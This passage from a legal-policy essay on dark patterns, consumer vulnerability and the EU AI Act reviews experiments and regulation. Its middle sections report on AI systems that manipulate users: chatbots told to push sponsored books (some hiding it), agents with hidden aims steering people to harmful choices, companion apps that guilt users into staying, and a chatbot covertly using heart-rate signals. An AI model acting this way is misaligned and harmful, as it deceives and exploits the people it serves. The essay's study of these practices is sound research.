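The British result is also less conclusive than it looks, because an experiment can miss a real difference. If half the people in each condition had degrees, then by a rough calculation false hierarchy could have raised first-click acceptance by about 12 percentage points more in one half than in the other, and the gap could still have been due to chance. That would be a fairly large difference, given that the overall effect was 22 points. The finding on income is a little less secure because participants' incomes differed somewhat between conditions despite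 the random assignment. The experiment shows that the designs work on people in general, but not that they work equally well on everyone.

There is good reason to expect broad labels to predict poorly who is swayed. Zac and colleagues cite work by Stango and Zinman on American survey data, in which the typical consumer showed 10 of 17 possible biases. Biases varied more among the most educated people than between the most and least educated groups. Whether someone has a degree therefore does little to predict which mistakes they tend to make.

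### Age

The evidence is slightly better for age, which is on the UCPD's list. In the BeanStocks experiment, older participants were somewhat more susceptible to false hierarchy and confirm shaming, but less susceptible to the roach motel. The oldest fifth, however, reacted less strongly to the first two designs than the age bands below them, though the margins of error were wide.

One explanation is that traits associated with age have opposing effects. The older participants were more trusting and less skilled with digital technology, which may have made them easier to sway, but they were also more patient and less impulsive, and knew more about finance. Patience would help against a roach motel, which works by wearing people out, but would be little use against a hidden button.

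The European Commission's *Understanding consumer vulnerability in the EU's key markets* (2016) reports on an earlier, much broader project covering all 28 countries then in the EU, plus Norway and Iceland. The researchers surveyed consumers and ran experiments in five countries. Energy customers aged 75 or over were less likely than those aged 35 to 44 to have difficulty obtaining or understanding information. But they were more likely to report trouble comparing and switching deals, and less likely to pick the best deal in the experiments. The Commission concluded that being young or being old can make people vulnerable, depending on the situation.

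These findings support Article 5(3)'s focus on the particular practice or product, and count against treating everyone over 75 as vulnerable in general.

The 2016 project also defined vulnerability so broadly that more than four-fifths of the consumers interviewed showed at least one sign of it. The definition had five parts, including a higher risk of bad outcomes, difficulty with information and susceptibility to certain marketing practices, and a third of consumers showed signs in several parts. When the researchers presented complex offers like those on the market, 37% of people failed to choose the best deal. According to the abstract of the final report, *Consumer vulnerability across key markets in the European Union*, features of the market were particularly important in explaining who was vulnerable.

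### Vulnerability through hurry

A 2022 study for the European Commission appeared to show directly that vulnerable consumers are easier to manipulate. It included an experiment with 7,430 people in Bulgaria, Germany, Italy, Poland, Spain and Sweden. According to the Universitat Oberta de Catalunya's *A rise in unfair online commercial practices in the European Union*, vulnerable consumers who saw dark patterns made choices that contradicted their own preferences 50.89% of the time, compared with 47.24% for average consumers who saw them.

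But the "vulnerable" consumers in this experiment were chosen at random, not for being old, sick or poor. Bogliacino, Pejsachowicz and colleagues explain in *Testing for Manipulation* that they paid these participants to decide quickly and paid the others to explain their decisions. The hurried participants stood in for vulnerable consumers, and the others for the average consumer.

The researchers' measure of manipulation is cleverer than counting purchases, because people who buy more may simply want the product. Participants first said how much money they would want for giving up data protection. They then chose between two entertainment packages, one of which was cheaper but passed their data to third parties. The researchers set the discount below the amount each person had named, so anyone who took the cheaper package contradicted their earlier answer. This comes close to the UCPD's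 test of whether a practice leads people to take decisions they would not otherwise have taken. The measure assumes that the earlier answers were accurate, but people are often unsure what their privacy is worth to them.

Among participants who took their time, hiding information behind a small menu raised contradictory choices by 25.5% of a standard deviation, a measure of how much people's choices vary. For a choice between two packages, that is at most about 13 percentage points. Messages that played on the fear of regret had about half that effect. Adding a picture chosen to suit how outgoing each person was raised the effect of these messages to 20.5% of a standard deviation.

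Hurry made choices worse with or without a dark pattern, and raised the rate of contradictory choices to as much as 45%. The dark patterns then had a smaller effect than they had on unhurried people, by between 8% and 12% of a standard deviation, probably because the hurried participants were already doing so badly. They contradicted themselves 50.89% of the time, about as often as if they had tossed a coin.

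This result supports the situational approach, because the researchers made people vulnerable by changing the conditions of the decision, not by selecting different people. But the gap between the two groups was under four percentage points, and being paid to hurry is very different from making a decision after midnight in the third week of a separation. The experiment also supports the use of group labels, since older participants and those with less education were more likely to contradict themselves.

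The researchers also tested a remedy by asking some participants to confirm their choice after seeing a summary of it, but this made no significant difference. The payment page in the British experiment stopped far more people, perhaps because people were asked for money there rather than another click. This is relevant to regulators such as the FCA, which requires firms to add helpful friction, because a confirmation step may not be enough.

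In a separate laboratory experiment by Bogliacino and colleagues, participants chose repeatedly between lotteries. Their choices gradually became more consistent, but they learned less when messages played on their emotions. Highlighting one option did not have the same effect, although the most effective design in the British experiment was a visual one. Results from one design or setting evidently do not carry over reliably to another.

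### How many victims a label would reach

The experiments suggest that education and age probably predict who is swayed to some degree, at least for some designs. But most victims can still be outside the labelled group. Suppose 1,000 people see a misleading subscription offer, and 200 of them belong to a protected group. Of the other 800, 30% sign up, or 240 people. If group members are a third more likely to sign up, 80 of them do, and three-quarters of the victims are outside the group. Even if members were twice as likely to sign up, two-thirds of the victims would be outside it.

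An order to stop the campaign would protect the other victims too. But most of the dark patterns in these experiments worked on ordinary adults, so Article 5(3) would not cover them, and an authority would usually have to rely on the general test and the average consumer. The experiments could help the authority, since after *Compass Banca* a court might accept evidence such as a 22-point jump in acceptance.

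### Giving in and being harmed

Most of these experiments measure whether people give in, and none measures what happens to them afterwards. In *Who is vulnerable to deceptive design patterns?* (2024), Rossi, Carli and colleagues divide vulnerability into susceptibility, meaning how easily a design influences someone, and the severity of the harm that follows. They borrow this structure from risk assessment, which combines how likely an event is with how bad it would be.

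Suppose an app uses a pale grey reject button to sell a subscription at €15 a month. It shows the offer to 1,000 people with savings and 1,000 people who usually run out of money before payday. In each group, 30% subscribe without meaning to, so the two groups are equally susceptible. The 300 with savings notice the charge on their next statement and cancel, losing €15 each. The other 300 are working two jobs or dealing with debt collectors, so they take three months to cancel and lose €45 each, plus a €25 overdraft charge.

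| | People with savings | People short of money |
|---|---|---|
| Share who give in | 30% | 30% |
| Loss for each person who gives in | €15 | €70 |
| Total loss for the group | €4,500 | €21,000 |
| Average loss per person who saw the offer | €4.50 | €21 |

An experiment that recorded only whether people clicked would find no difference between these groups, although the poorer group lost nearly five times as much money as the group with savings. Even if the people with savings had given in twice as often, they would have lost €9,000, less than half of what the poorer group lost. The figures also understate the difference in harm, because €70 may be most of a week's food budget for somebody in the poorer group.

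Deceptive Design also argues that when two people fall for the same trick, the one with time to spare will put it right, while the other may never get round to it.

This distinction may explain why the 2016 project and the BeanStocks experiment seem to disagree about whether money affects vulnerability. The Commission reported that people in financial difficulty were generally more likely to be vulnerable, but much of what it counted was bad outcomes and trouble getting suitable products. Zac and colleagues counted clicks and payments. Poor people could have worse outcomes without being easier to trick.

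Surveys give some idea of which consumers fare worse. The Behavioural Insights Team, a British research consultancy, reviewed the evidence in 2024 for the charity Citizens Advice. Its review cites a survey in which 26% of consumers said they had signed up for a subscription by accident. The figure was 46% both among people with mental health problems and among people receiving Universal Credit, a British benefit for people on low incomes. In other research by the charity, disabled people were almost twice as likely to report having used a "buy now, pay later" loan by accident.

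These large gaps do not show that people in these groups are easier to trick. They may see more such offers, since lenders have reason to advertise to people short of cash. They may also remember an accidental subscription better because it did them more harm. A survey of outcomes alone cannot separate these explanations.

Group labels are easier to defend on the basis of how much people are harmed than how easily they are swayed. Even if everyone is equally likely to be manipulated, an authority with a small budget has good reason to start with the people who lose most. But the groups this would prioritise, such as people in debt or without free time, are not on the EU's list, although the UK's 2024 Act could cover them.

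Rossi and colleagues go further, writing that digital vulnerability "does not overlap with traditionally protected groups". Taken literally, this is too strong, since they accept that children and some others deserve special protection, and older people did somewhat worse in several of the studies. They mean that a list of groups is not enough. They sort the causes of vulnerability into micro, meso and macro factors, roughly from the individual up to society. Some of these affect everyone, while others fall harder on certain people. Their article maps existing research and does not report a new experiment, so it cannot show how much each factor matters.

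### Who and what the experiments leave out

The Behavioural Insights Team found good theoretical reasons to expect unequal effects, but little evidence of how large they are. It looked at 20 online selling practices and found no study of whether they disproportionately harm people with learning difficulties, and only one focused on people with disabilities. For eight of the practices, it found no study of unequal effects on any vulnerable group. One of these was drip pricing, in which a seller adds charges one by one during checkout.

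Legal scholars have mostly relied on theory rather than new data when writing about how to regulate dark patterns. Yi and Li (2024), in *Mapping the Scholarship of Dark Pattern Regulation*, reviewed 65 papers on the subject and found that 40 of the 50 law papers were purely theoretical.

The experiments also leave out many of the people the law has protected longest. Strahilevitz (2022), in slides for California's privacy agency, describes the American samples as resembling the online adult population. All of Zac and colleagues' participants were adults who had joined a research platform and could finish a 15- to 20-minute survey on a computer. The researchers also removed anyone who failed either of two attention checks, which is normal practice but would probably exclude a man with moderate dementia even if he had managed to sign up. The finding that dark patterns work across the population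 therefore applies only to adults who can complete an online survey, and it is not a reason to drop special protection for children or people with severe impairments.

Temporary states are just as hard to study. The Behavioural Insights Team expects people to be more susceptible when worry takes up their attention or strong emotions affect their judgement, and gives bereaved people as an example. It also warns that simulated online experiments may fail to capture such moments. A volunteer evaluating a website for a small fee is probably fairly calm. So these experiments are a poor test of the situational approach, as well as of labels for people with severe impairments.

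Nearly all the designs were also the same for everyone who saw them. The exception was the picture matched to how outgoing a person was, a crude form of personalisation. When everyone sees the same grey button, researchers can compare its average effects on graduates and on everybody else. But a seller who can show each person whichever design works best on them does not need to know whether they have a degree, and comparisons between groups may then be of little use for predicting who is at risk.

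## Can AI-driven marketing find and use a person's weak moments?

A seller may gain more from knowing that a customer is upset, tired or short of money tonight than from knowing her age or education. People who worry about AI-driven marketing tend to assume that software can detect such moments, that people are easier to sell to during them, and that companies take advantage of this. Any one of these could be true without the others. For example, a company might detect distress and not use it, or try to exploit it and sell nothing extra.

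### Detecting a passing state

*Against Algorithmic Exploitation of Human Vulnerabilities* (Strümke, Slavkovik and Stachl, 2023) reviewed what machine learning could infer about people's minds from their online behaviour. By then researchers had used social media posts and smartphone data to predict personality and, less reliably, depression. Passing emotions were harder to recognise. Studies of depression often used typical online behaviour in place of a clinical diagnosis, and the resulting models did not generalise well.

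An advertiser might rely on such a model even though a doctor could not. Suppose 2% of ordinary users and 6% of newly separated people would buy the accountant's coaching course. If the system labels people as newly separated and is wrong about half of them, 4% of the people it labels would still buy, twice the ordinary rate.

A system that learns from feedback may be able to use a person's vulnerability without labelling the person as vulnerable. In an example from Strümke and colleagues, a recommender system learns that a depressed user spends longer on sad posts and shows them more, which may make the depression worse.

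The best-known report of a company looking for people's low moments appeared in *The Australian* in 2017 and described a confidential Facebook document. According to Strümke and colleagues, the document concerned users as young as 14 who felt "worthless", "insecure" or "a failure", and "moments when young people need a confidence boost". Facebook replied that it offered no tools for targeting people by their emotional state, and that the research relied on anonymous, aggregated data and was never used to decide who saw an advert. The leak is good evidence that people at Facebook thought such states could be detected and might interest advertisers. It is weaker evidence that anyone bought adverts targeted this way, and no evidence that the inferences were accurate.

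People now also tell software directly about their feelings and circumstances. If someone asks a chatbot how to tell her children about a separation, the company does not have to infer it from her searches for flats. OpenAI has to recognise such conversations to keep adverts out of some of them, under rules discussed below. A system that can detect grief or relationship trouble in order to withhold adverts could also be used to show adverts at those moments.

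The evidence is fairly good for troubles that people disclose or that change what they search for, as a separation does. It is much weaker for moods that software must infer from behaviour alone.

### Chatbots that sell

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested whether a chatbot can steer shoppers. In January and February 2026, the researchers recruited 2,012 American adults who regularly read e-books. Each participant browsed a catalogue of about 5,500 Kindle titles and chose one, expecting to receive it afterwards. The researchers randomly chose a fifth of the books to be "sponsored", so shoppers unaffected by the promotion would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

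Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the others talked to a chatbot that ran on one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. In three groups, the researchers told the chatbot to talk people into the sponsored books.

| How participants shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Score for spotting the promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
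| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The score in the last column shows what share of the books a participant named as promoted were actually sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero.

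Replacing the search page with a chatbot made little difference by itself, but instructing the chatbot to persuade made a very large difference with all five models. The chatbots praised the sponsored books at length and described the others briefly or with caveats. Participants were more likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot criticized the alternatives, but the chatbots chose their own tactics, so this does not prove that the criticism caused the choices.

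The warning and labels lowered the figure by 5.7 points, a difference that could be due to chance. This seems to count against the theory of manipulation as hidden influence, according to which people who know about an influence can discount it. Salvi and colleagues suggest that participants saw the labels but did not apply them to the chatbot's arguments. If so, part of the influence stayed hidden despite the labels and the result is compatible with the theory, but a law that relied on labels would achieve little.

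The experiment shows more clearly that shoppers were steered than that they were harmed. Participants could swap their book for $1, and roughly a third kept it, whichever way they had shopped. When the researchers revealed which books they had promoted, the share who kept their book fell by only about five percentage points in the groups that had used a persuasive chatbot. The researchers picked the sponsored books at random, so those books were no worse on average than the rest, whereas a real shop would promote whatever earned it most. People may be more careful with €1,900, though, than with an e-book priced like a paperback.

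In a trial reported in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people hypothetical problems, each with one good option and three harmful ones. In the shopping problems, the harmful options included products that did not exist and products that would make the buyer dependent on them. Participants rated the options, discussed them with an AI agent, and rated them again. Some agents tried to help, while others had a hidden aim of promoting a harmful option.

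In the shopping problems, people who talked to a manipulative agent moved to a harmful option about 60% of the time. For the helpful agent, Sabour and colleagues report 28.3% in their results and 35.8% in their abstract, but the gap is large either way. In emotional problems, such as how to handle a conflict, the figures were about 42% with a manipulative agent and 13% with the helpful one. Giving some of the manipulative agents a list of established psychological tactics made almost no difference to how often people moved to a harmful option. Most participants rated even the manipulative agents as helpful.

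Participants with lower self-esteem tended to make more harmful choices in the shopping problems, which gives some support for taking a person's state into account. But the researchers had screened out people whose physical or mental health put them at risk of distress, and participants weren't spending real money.

A chatbot can only do this if its operator asks and the model complies. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes earlier work in which most of 23 leading models, after a gentle nudge from the operator, recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative. In its own tests, the most effective short prompt from the user cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average across ten open-source models, and to zero in two OpenAI models. Such a prompt would help a shopper comparing flights more than it would have helped the accountant, who was not comparing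 anything.

None of these experiments tested people in a weak moment. The shoppers were ordinary adults doing a paid task, and the chatbot nearly tripled the rate at which they chose sponsored books without any information about their marriages. This supports regulating selling methods whoever the customer is. The experiments don't show whether a seller who also knew about a customer's marriage would sell even more effectively.

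### Choosing the moment

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied the moment when users say goodbye to AI companions, which are chatbots that play a friend, partner or confidant. Users often say goodbye before logging off, as they would to a person, so the software does not have to infer that they are about to leave. Companies that earn money from adverts, subscriptions or extra features have a reason to keep them talking.

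The researchers audited six popular companion apps. In 200 conversations per app, a language model played the user, exchanged four messages with the app and then said goodbye. Five of the apps responded with emotional manipulation in 37.4% of cases on average, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. Some replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon or hurting the companion's feelings, and others described the companion physically holding the user back. The sixth app, Flourish, never responded manipulatively. It presents itself as a wellness service, belongs to a public benefit corporation and sold no premium extras at the time.

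De Freitas and colleagues then ran an experiment in which 1,161 American adults chatted with an AI companion called Jessie for 15 minutes and said goodbye. When Jessie replied with a polite goodbye, people stayed for an average of 16 more seconds and sent 0.2 more messages. When Jessie said it had one more thing to tell them, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. Four other tactics, including guilt and pretending to grab the user's arm, worked less well but still kept people longer than the polite goodbye.

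People stayed out of curiosity and anger, not enjoyment. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that had continued, and in three-quarters of them the user said again that they wanted to leave. This is close to what critics mean by exploiting a weakness, because people kept doing something they had just said they wanted to stop.

The effect was small in absolute terms, at most 82 extra seconds, and nobody bought anything. In a further experiment the same tactics made people more inclined to give up the app, so a company that uses them may lose customers. The experiment compared different messages at the same moment, so it shows which words work on someone who is leaving, but not whether people are easier to influence then than at other times.

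*Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing whether software can use a person's state. In the study, 24 people wore virtual reality headsets that measured heart rate and pupil size. Each person had four conversations with a chatbot that argued against one of their opinions, on subjects such as education or the cost of living. In two, the chatbot received the measurements and an instruction to infer the person's state and adapt its tone without mentioning the signals. In the other two, it received neither.

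Before participants knew about the sensing, they rated the chatbot with access to their signals at 3.75 out of 7 for persuasiveness, against 2.33 for the chatbot without it. Across all four conversations, participants moved towards the chatbot's opinion in 25 of 47 cases with the signals and 12 of 46 without them. The researchers told everyone about the sensing halfway through, after which the gap in the ratings shrank to 0.33 points. They could not tell whether the disclosure or tiredness with the task was responsible, because the disclosure always came at the same point.

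These are striking results for a hidden signal, but the comparison changed two things at once, because the chatbot was told to adapt only when it also received the measurements. No group had a chatbot working from false measurements. The chatbot also asked fewer questions when it had the signals, so it may have persuaded people by sounding more confident. If so, a chatbot with the wrong heart rates might have done just as well. Wei and colleagues did not test whether the chatbot identified people's emotions correctly. The sample was also tiny, and the study measured changes in opinion, not spending.

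The experiments are therefore good evidence that AI systems can change what people choose, but there is only preliminary evidence that the systems do this more effectively by acting on a person's temporary state.

### How much personalisation adds

There is more research on tailoring messages to lasting characteristics, and the results are mixed. Wei and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4 did better than human debaters when it had basic personal information about its opponents. They also cite large studies in which targeting added little to a well-written general prompt. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) found that personalised appeals for donations raised more than general ones in one experiment but not in the other.

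Part of the explanation is what the researchers compared. If an AI system with personal information persuades people better than a human does, the advantage may come only partly from the information, because the AI is also more fluent. Comparing a personalised message with a good general message from the same model is a harder test, because the general message already contains the best arguments, and knowing that the reader is a 41-year-old woman may not help the model find a better one.

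In both donation experiments, messages tailored to the wrong sort of person did worse than general ones. A seller that misjudges some customers could therefore lose what it gains from the others. This gives companies an incentive to collect more data, but crude targeting may also protect consumers a little.

Most of this work on targeting uses age, sex, personality or political views. Experiments on dark patterns suggest that such broad characteristics are weak guides to who gives in, so it is not surprising that they often add little. The seller of a "fresh start" course learns much more from a customer's recent separation than from their date of birth. The weak results for demographic targeting don't show that well-timed offers fail, because hardly anyone has tested such offers.

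A small effect could also be worth a lot of money. If a general advert for the course persuaded 3% of a million people who talk to the chatbot, and a personalised one persuaded 3.3%, the company would gain 3,000 more sales, worth €5.7 million. A trial with a few hundred participants would be far too small to detect that difference.

Claims that AI persuades better than people need similar care. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025), which combined the results of earlier studies, did not find enough evidence of an overall difference between language models and humans. The results varied a great deal, apparently with the subject and with how interactive the exchange was. But a chatbot can affect consumers without being more persuasive than a good salesman, because it can reach them when they would not otherwise be talking to one, as it did the accountant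 at 12.40 on a Thursday night.

### What sellers do with people's circumstances

Companies have long sold lists of people in difficult circumstances. In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission reported on nine data brokers, companies that compile and sell information about consumers. Their categories included "Expectant Parent", "Diabetes Interest" and "Rural Everlasting", which covered single people over 66 with little education and low net worth. Most of these describe lasting characteristics. Pregnancy is an exception, as is the "recently divorced" segment that Zard mentions.

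The same agency published early findings on personalised pricing in January 2025, from a study of firms that help retailers with pricing. Retailers could use details such as mouse movements and the items a shopper had left in a basket to set prices. In one hypothetical example from agency staff, a shop shows more expensive baby thermometers to someone it thinks is a new parent. The findings show that retailers can get these tools, but not how often they use them to charge people more when they are in trouble.

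The audit of companion apps is the most direct evidence on practice, because the researchers recorded what the apps did. It cannot show whether anyone intended the clinging replies. A developer might have written them into the app's instructions, or a model might have learned them from dialogue in fiction. There is much less evidence that large advertising companies deliberately time offers to reach people in distress, and much of what would settle the question is in the companies' own records.

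### Advertising in AI assistants

Advertising has reached the AI assistants with which people discuss their troubles. Meta (2025) announced that from 16 December 2025 it would use people's conversations with its AI features to personalise the adverts on its platforms. OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. Google is testing new advert formats in AI Mode, its conversational search, and Android Authority's *Gemini's clean chat interface may not stay ad-free for long* (2026) reports that a Google executive was open to adverts in the Gemini app. Amazon has planned to advertise during conversations with Alexa+, according to 9to5Mac's *Meta will use your chats with AI to sell hyper-targeted ads*.

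According to OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT*, users of the Free and Go plans may see a labelled advert below an answer. The system chooses the advert based partly on the current conversation and, if the user has personalisation on, on past chats and ChatGPT's memory of them. Advertisers don't see the conversations, and OpenAI says adverts don't influence ChatGPT's answers.

If that separation holds, ChatGPT is more like the chatbot that only listed sponsored books first, which hardly changed what people chose, than the one that argued for those books. However, a user can also message an advertiser through an advert to ask questions before buying, and the separation does not help her there because the advertiser is answering.

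Under its *Ad policies* (2026, updated 20 November), OpenAI does not place adverts in certain conversations that reveal a real person's grief, loneliness, relationship distress, serious financial hardship or unhealthy dependence on ChatGPT. It considers whether the subject is central to the conversation, so a passing mention may not keep adverts out. These rules come close to a situational approach to vulnerability.

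OpenAI's advertising rules have two weaknesses. The first is that OpenAI can change them when it likes. It has updated the policy seven times since March 2026, though several updates only clarified it. In April it stopped excluding adverts by default from conversations about medical, legal and financial advice. The second is that the rules depend on what the user reveals. Approved American lenders may now advertise personal loans. A user who writes that she cannot pay the rent should see no adverts, but a user in the same position who only asks how to borrow $2,000 might.

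OpenAI shows no adverts to accounts that it identifies as belonging to people under 18. It relies on the age on the account and, where available, a model that predicts age from signals such as when someone uses ChatGPT and what they discuss. A 16-year-old whom the model misclassifies as an adult could still see adverts. The model is also a form of profiling, so even the simplest protected group can be hard to protect online without studying everyone's behaviour.

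Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (2026) describes an outside test of where the adverts appear, run by SE Ranking, a company that sells advert-tracking tools. SE Ranking entered 50,006 commercial prompts on 23 July and got an advert for 25.94% of them, and for 28.69% of those about healthcare. Search Engine Journal points out that this does not show that the safeguards failed, because the prompts were shopping queries, not accounts of someone's illness. The test also suggests that the targeting is still crude, since about one advert in seven was no closer in subject to its own prompt than to a random one.

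Meta's protection is narrower. MacRumors (2025) reports that users cannot opt out of having their AI conversations used for advertising, though they can limit adverts on particular topics. Meta says it will not use sensitive subjects to target adverts, which iAfrica lists as religious and political views, sexual orientation, health, and racial or ethnic identity. These are mostly categories that data protection law already treats as sensitive, and they do not include divorce or unpaid debt.

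Under OpenAI's rules, the accountant should see no adverts during a long conversation about the end of her marriage. If she asked about one-bedroom flats the next morning, she might see an advert, and with personalisation switched on, her earlier chats could help select it. Meta's published exclusions would not stop it from using her separation to target adverts. Living in the EU would at first have protected her from both companies' use of her chats, because Meta left the EU out when it introduced the change and OpenAI did not initially offer personalised adverts there.

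## What the EU's AI Act and the proposed Digital Fairness Act protect

OpenAI's policy should keep adverts out of a long conversation about the end of the accountant's marriage, but OpenAI can change its policy more easily than the EU can change its laws. Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 of the AI Act has prohibited some AI systems that manipulate people or exploit their vulnerabilities. The proposed Digital Fairness Act (DFA) would add rules for traders who sell to consumers, whether or not they use AI. Both texts combine protection for named groups with bans on selling methods, and take only limited account of a person's circumstances.

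### How the AI Act's list grew

Article 5(1)(b) of the AI Act prohibits AI systems that exploit certain vulnerabilities. Legislators changed the list of vulnerabilities during negotiations.

| Version | Vulnerabilities covered | Harm required |
|---|---|---|
| Commission's proposal, April 2021 | Age, physical or mental disability | Physical or psychological |
| Parliament's amendments, June 2023 | Known or predicted personality traits, social or economic situation, age, physical or mental ability | Significant |
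| Final Act, June 2024 | Age, disability, a specific social or economic situation | Significant |

The 2021 version of the AI Act protected only listed vulnerable groups. A lender could have used AI to find and exploit people in debt, because debt was not on the list and losing money did not count as physical or psychological harm.

Parliament's version would have covered a system that predicted someone was impulsive and used that prediction to sell them things. This was close to what Cohen had wanted, since machine learning can find weaknesses that no legislator would think to list. The final text leaves out personality traits but keeps a person's social or economic situation, so the list is longer than in the 2021 proposal but still closed.

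Under the final text of the AI Act, an authority must show that somebody placed an AI system on the market, put it into service or used it, and that the system exploited a vulnerability that a person or group has because of age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It must also show that the aim or effect was to materially distort someone's behaviour, and that the distorted behaviour caused significant harm to that person or somebody else, or was reasonably likely to.

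The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets these conditions. They are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can settle what Article 5 means. According to the guidelines, both providers, who supply an AI system, and deployers, who use it, can breach the ban. In the accountant's case, both the advertising platform and the coaching company could probably breach it.

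Some of the Commission's examples for Article 5(1)(b) concern selling. A chatbot that offers mental health support could exploit the limited intellectual capacities of people with mental disabilities to sell them expensive medical products. Another system might aim unnecessary insurance at older people with reduced cognitive capacity. Unlike Article 5(1)(a), Article 5(1)(b) does not require an authority to show that these people became less able to make an informed decision. The Commission explains that their vulnerabilities already reduce that ability.

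### Debt, unemployment and loneliness

The Act does not define a "specific social or economic situation", but its preamble gives people in extreme poverty and ethnic or religious minorities as examples. The European Commission takes "specific" to mean a legal status or membership of a vulnerable social or economic group, not something unique to one person. It expects the category to cover mostly long-term characteristics, but accepts that temporary unemployment, over-indebtedness and migration status may also be covered.

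The Commission's guidelines exclude "grievances or loneliness" because anyone can experience them and they are not specific in a socio-economic sense, but add that Article 5(1)(a) may cover the exploitation of such states. The guidelines use the word "grievances" rather than "grief", but the same reasoning would exclude most mourners.

Part of this reasoning is weak, since anyone can also lose a job or fall into debt. The better reason for the distinction is that unemployment and debt concern a person's economic position, and loneliness does not. That is a fair reading of the words, but it gives odd results. If a friend of the accountant lost her job in March, and the coaching company used its software to find her and sell her the same €1,900 course at the same hour, the friend might be able to rely on Article 5(1)(b), but the accountant probably could not.

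The accountant's lawyer could answer that divorce changes a person's legal status, and that newly separated people are a social group. The guidelines do not explicitly rule this out. But the Commission wants authorities to interpret Article 5 narrowly, because breaches carry the highest fines in the Act, up to €35 million or, for a company, 7% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher.

Sellers seldom have a record that a customer is poor, so the guidelines also cover indirect signs of poverty. Using an algorithm to advertise predatory loans to people in low-income postcodes who are in dire financial trouble would exploit their economic situation. Choosing customers by phone model, city size or how often they travel would not, because these details do not identify people in a specific situation. A system that combined dozens of such details might still pick out people in debt, and an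 inspector would need to see its output to find out.

Under the guidelines, a company has not automatically exploited poor people if its system treats them worse because of biased training data. It does exploit them if it knows that the system unlawfully discriminates against them and that significant harm is reasonably likely, and does nothing to correct it.

### Manipulative techniques, whoever the target is

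Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, whether or not those people belong to a vulnerable group. The distortion must appreciably impair someone's ability to make an informed decision, lead to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Apart from the harm requirement, most of this wording resembles the general test in the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (UCPD).

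A subliminal technique works below or beyond conscious awareness, such as an image flashed too briefly for the viewer to notice. The Act does not define a purposefully manipulative technique, but the European Commission describes it as one designed to influence people in a way that undermines their autonomy, or that objectively aims to do so. Such techniques typically exploit cognitive biases, psychological vulnerabilities or "situational factors" that make people easier to influence. So the accountant's separation can still be relevant under Article 5(1)(a), although it is not on the list in Article 5(1)(b).

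The Act's concept of manipulation is broader than the philosophers' concept of hidden influence. The Commission thinks manipulation is covert in most cases, but the Act's preamble also covers techniques that people notice but cannot resist. In the bookshop experiment by Salvi and colleagues, a warning and "Sponsored" labels did little to reduce the chatbot's influence, so a seller could not assume that similar labels put its chatbot outside the ban.

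The Commission says the ban can apply even if no human intended the manipulation, although the word "purposefully" seems to require intent. It says a system may pick up manipulative techniques from its training data, or because they lead to better feedback. If a court accepts that reading, the coaching company could not defend itself by saying that nobody chose to target newly separated people. But the Commission makes an exception where the manipulative behaviour is incidental and the provider has taken suitable steps to prevent and reduce harm. A company that tests its system and corrects the problems it finds is therefore at much less legal risk than one that does not.

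The guidelines also address how to judge an offer that only one person sees, a problem that has troubled scholars of the UCPD. An authority normally considers the average individual in the targeted group, but it may examine the effect on a specific person if the manipulation is so closely tailored that the usual approach is difficult or ineffective. The Commission can justify this more easily under the AI Act than under Article 5 of the UCPD, because the AI Act refers to the behaviour of "a person or a group of persons".

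One of the Commission's examples of manipulation closely resembles the accountant's case. An advertising system secretly infers consumers' emotions and offers them products at higher prices when they are most likely to buy. The Commission contrasts this with a company that openly analyses customers' emotions to give them better support. The coaching company inferred a life event, not an emotion, and as far as anyone knows it charged the accountant the usual price, but it did choose its moment secretly.

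Inferring emotions is usually lawful under the AI Act. The ban in Article 5(1)(f) on AI systems that infer emotions applies only in workplaces and educational institutions, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons. A shop could measure its customers' heart rate with a headset, as Wei and colleagues did in their experiment, without breaching that rule. An authority would have to object to how the shop used the readings.

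The guidelines also state that personalised advertising is not manipulative in itself, and that it is less likely to be so if the company complies with data protection and consumer law. The risk is that authorities will give too much weight to paperwork. Consent must be free and informed to count, but the accountant may well have clicked "accept" on every website she used that fortnight, and she probably did not understand what she had agreed to.

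### How much harm is significant

Both bans require significant harm, which the UCPD does not. When the European Commission assesses harm, it considers how severe it is, its context and cumulative effects, its scale and intensity, how vulnerable the affected people are, and how long it lasts or whether it is reversible. Physical, psychological and financial harm all count.

A small loss to each person is not enough, however many people are affected, because the guidelines say that the individual effects must always be material and significant. If a manipulative chatbot gets two million people to spend €4 each on something they do not want, the AI Act probably does not apply, even though they lose €8 million in total. A consumer authority could still act under the UCPD.

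The criterion of cumulative effects helps customers who lose a little at a time. Under the guidelines, short-term, reversible effects may be significant if they occur often, which could cover an app that gets someone to spend €3 400 times. This partly answers the objection that the law misses gradual harm when it judges each decision separately.

The accountant's €1,900 loss is a borderline case, and an authority that wanted a strong first case would probably choose another. The company delivered a real course. The loss might be bearable for someone with savings but serious for someone who has just started paying rent alone. Her circumstances therefore affect the assessment of harm, even though the rule does not require her to belong to a vulnerable group.

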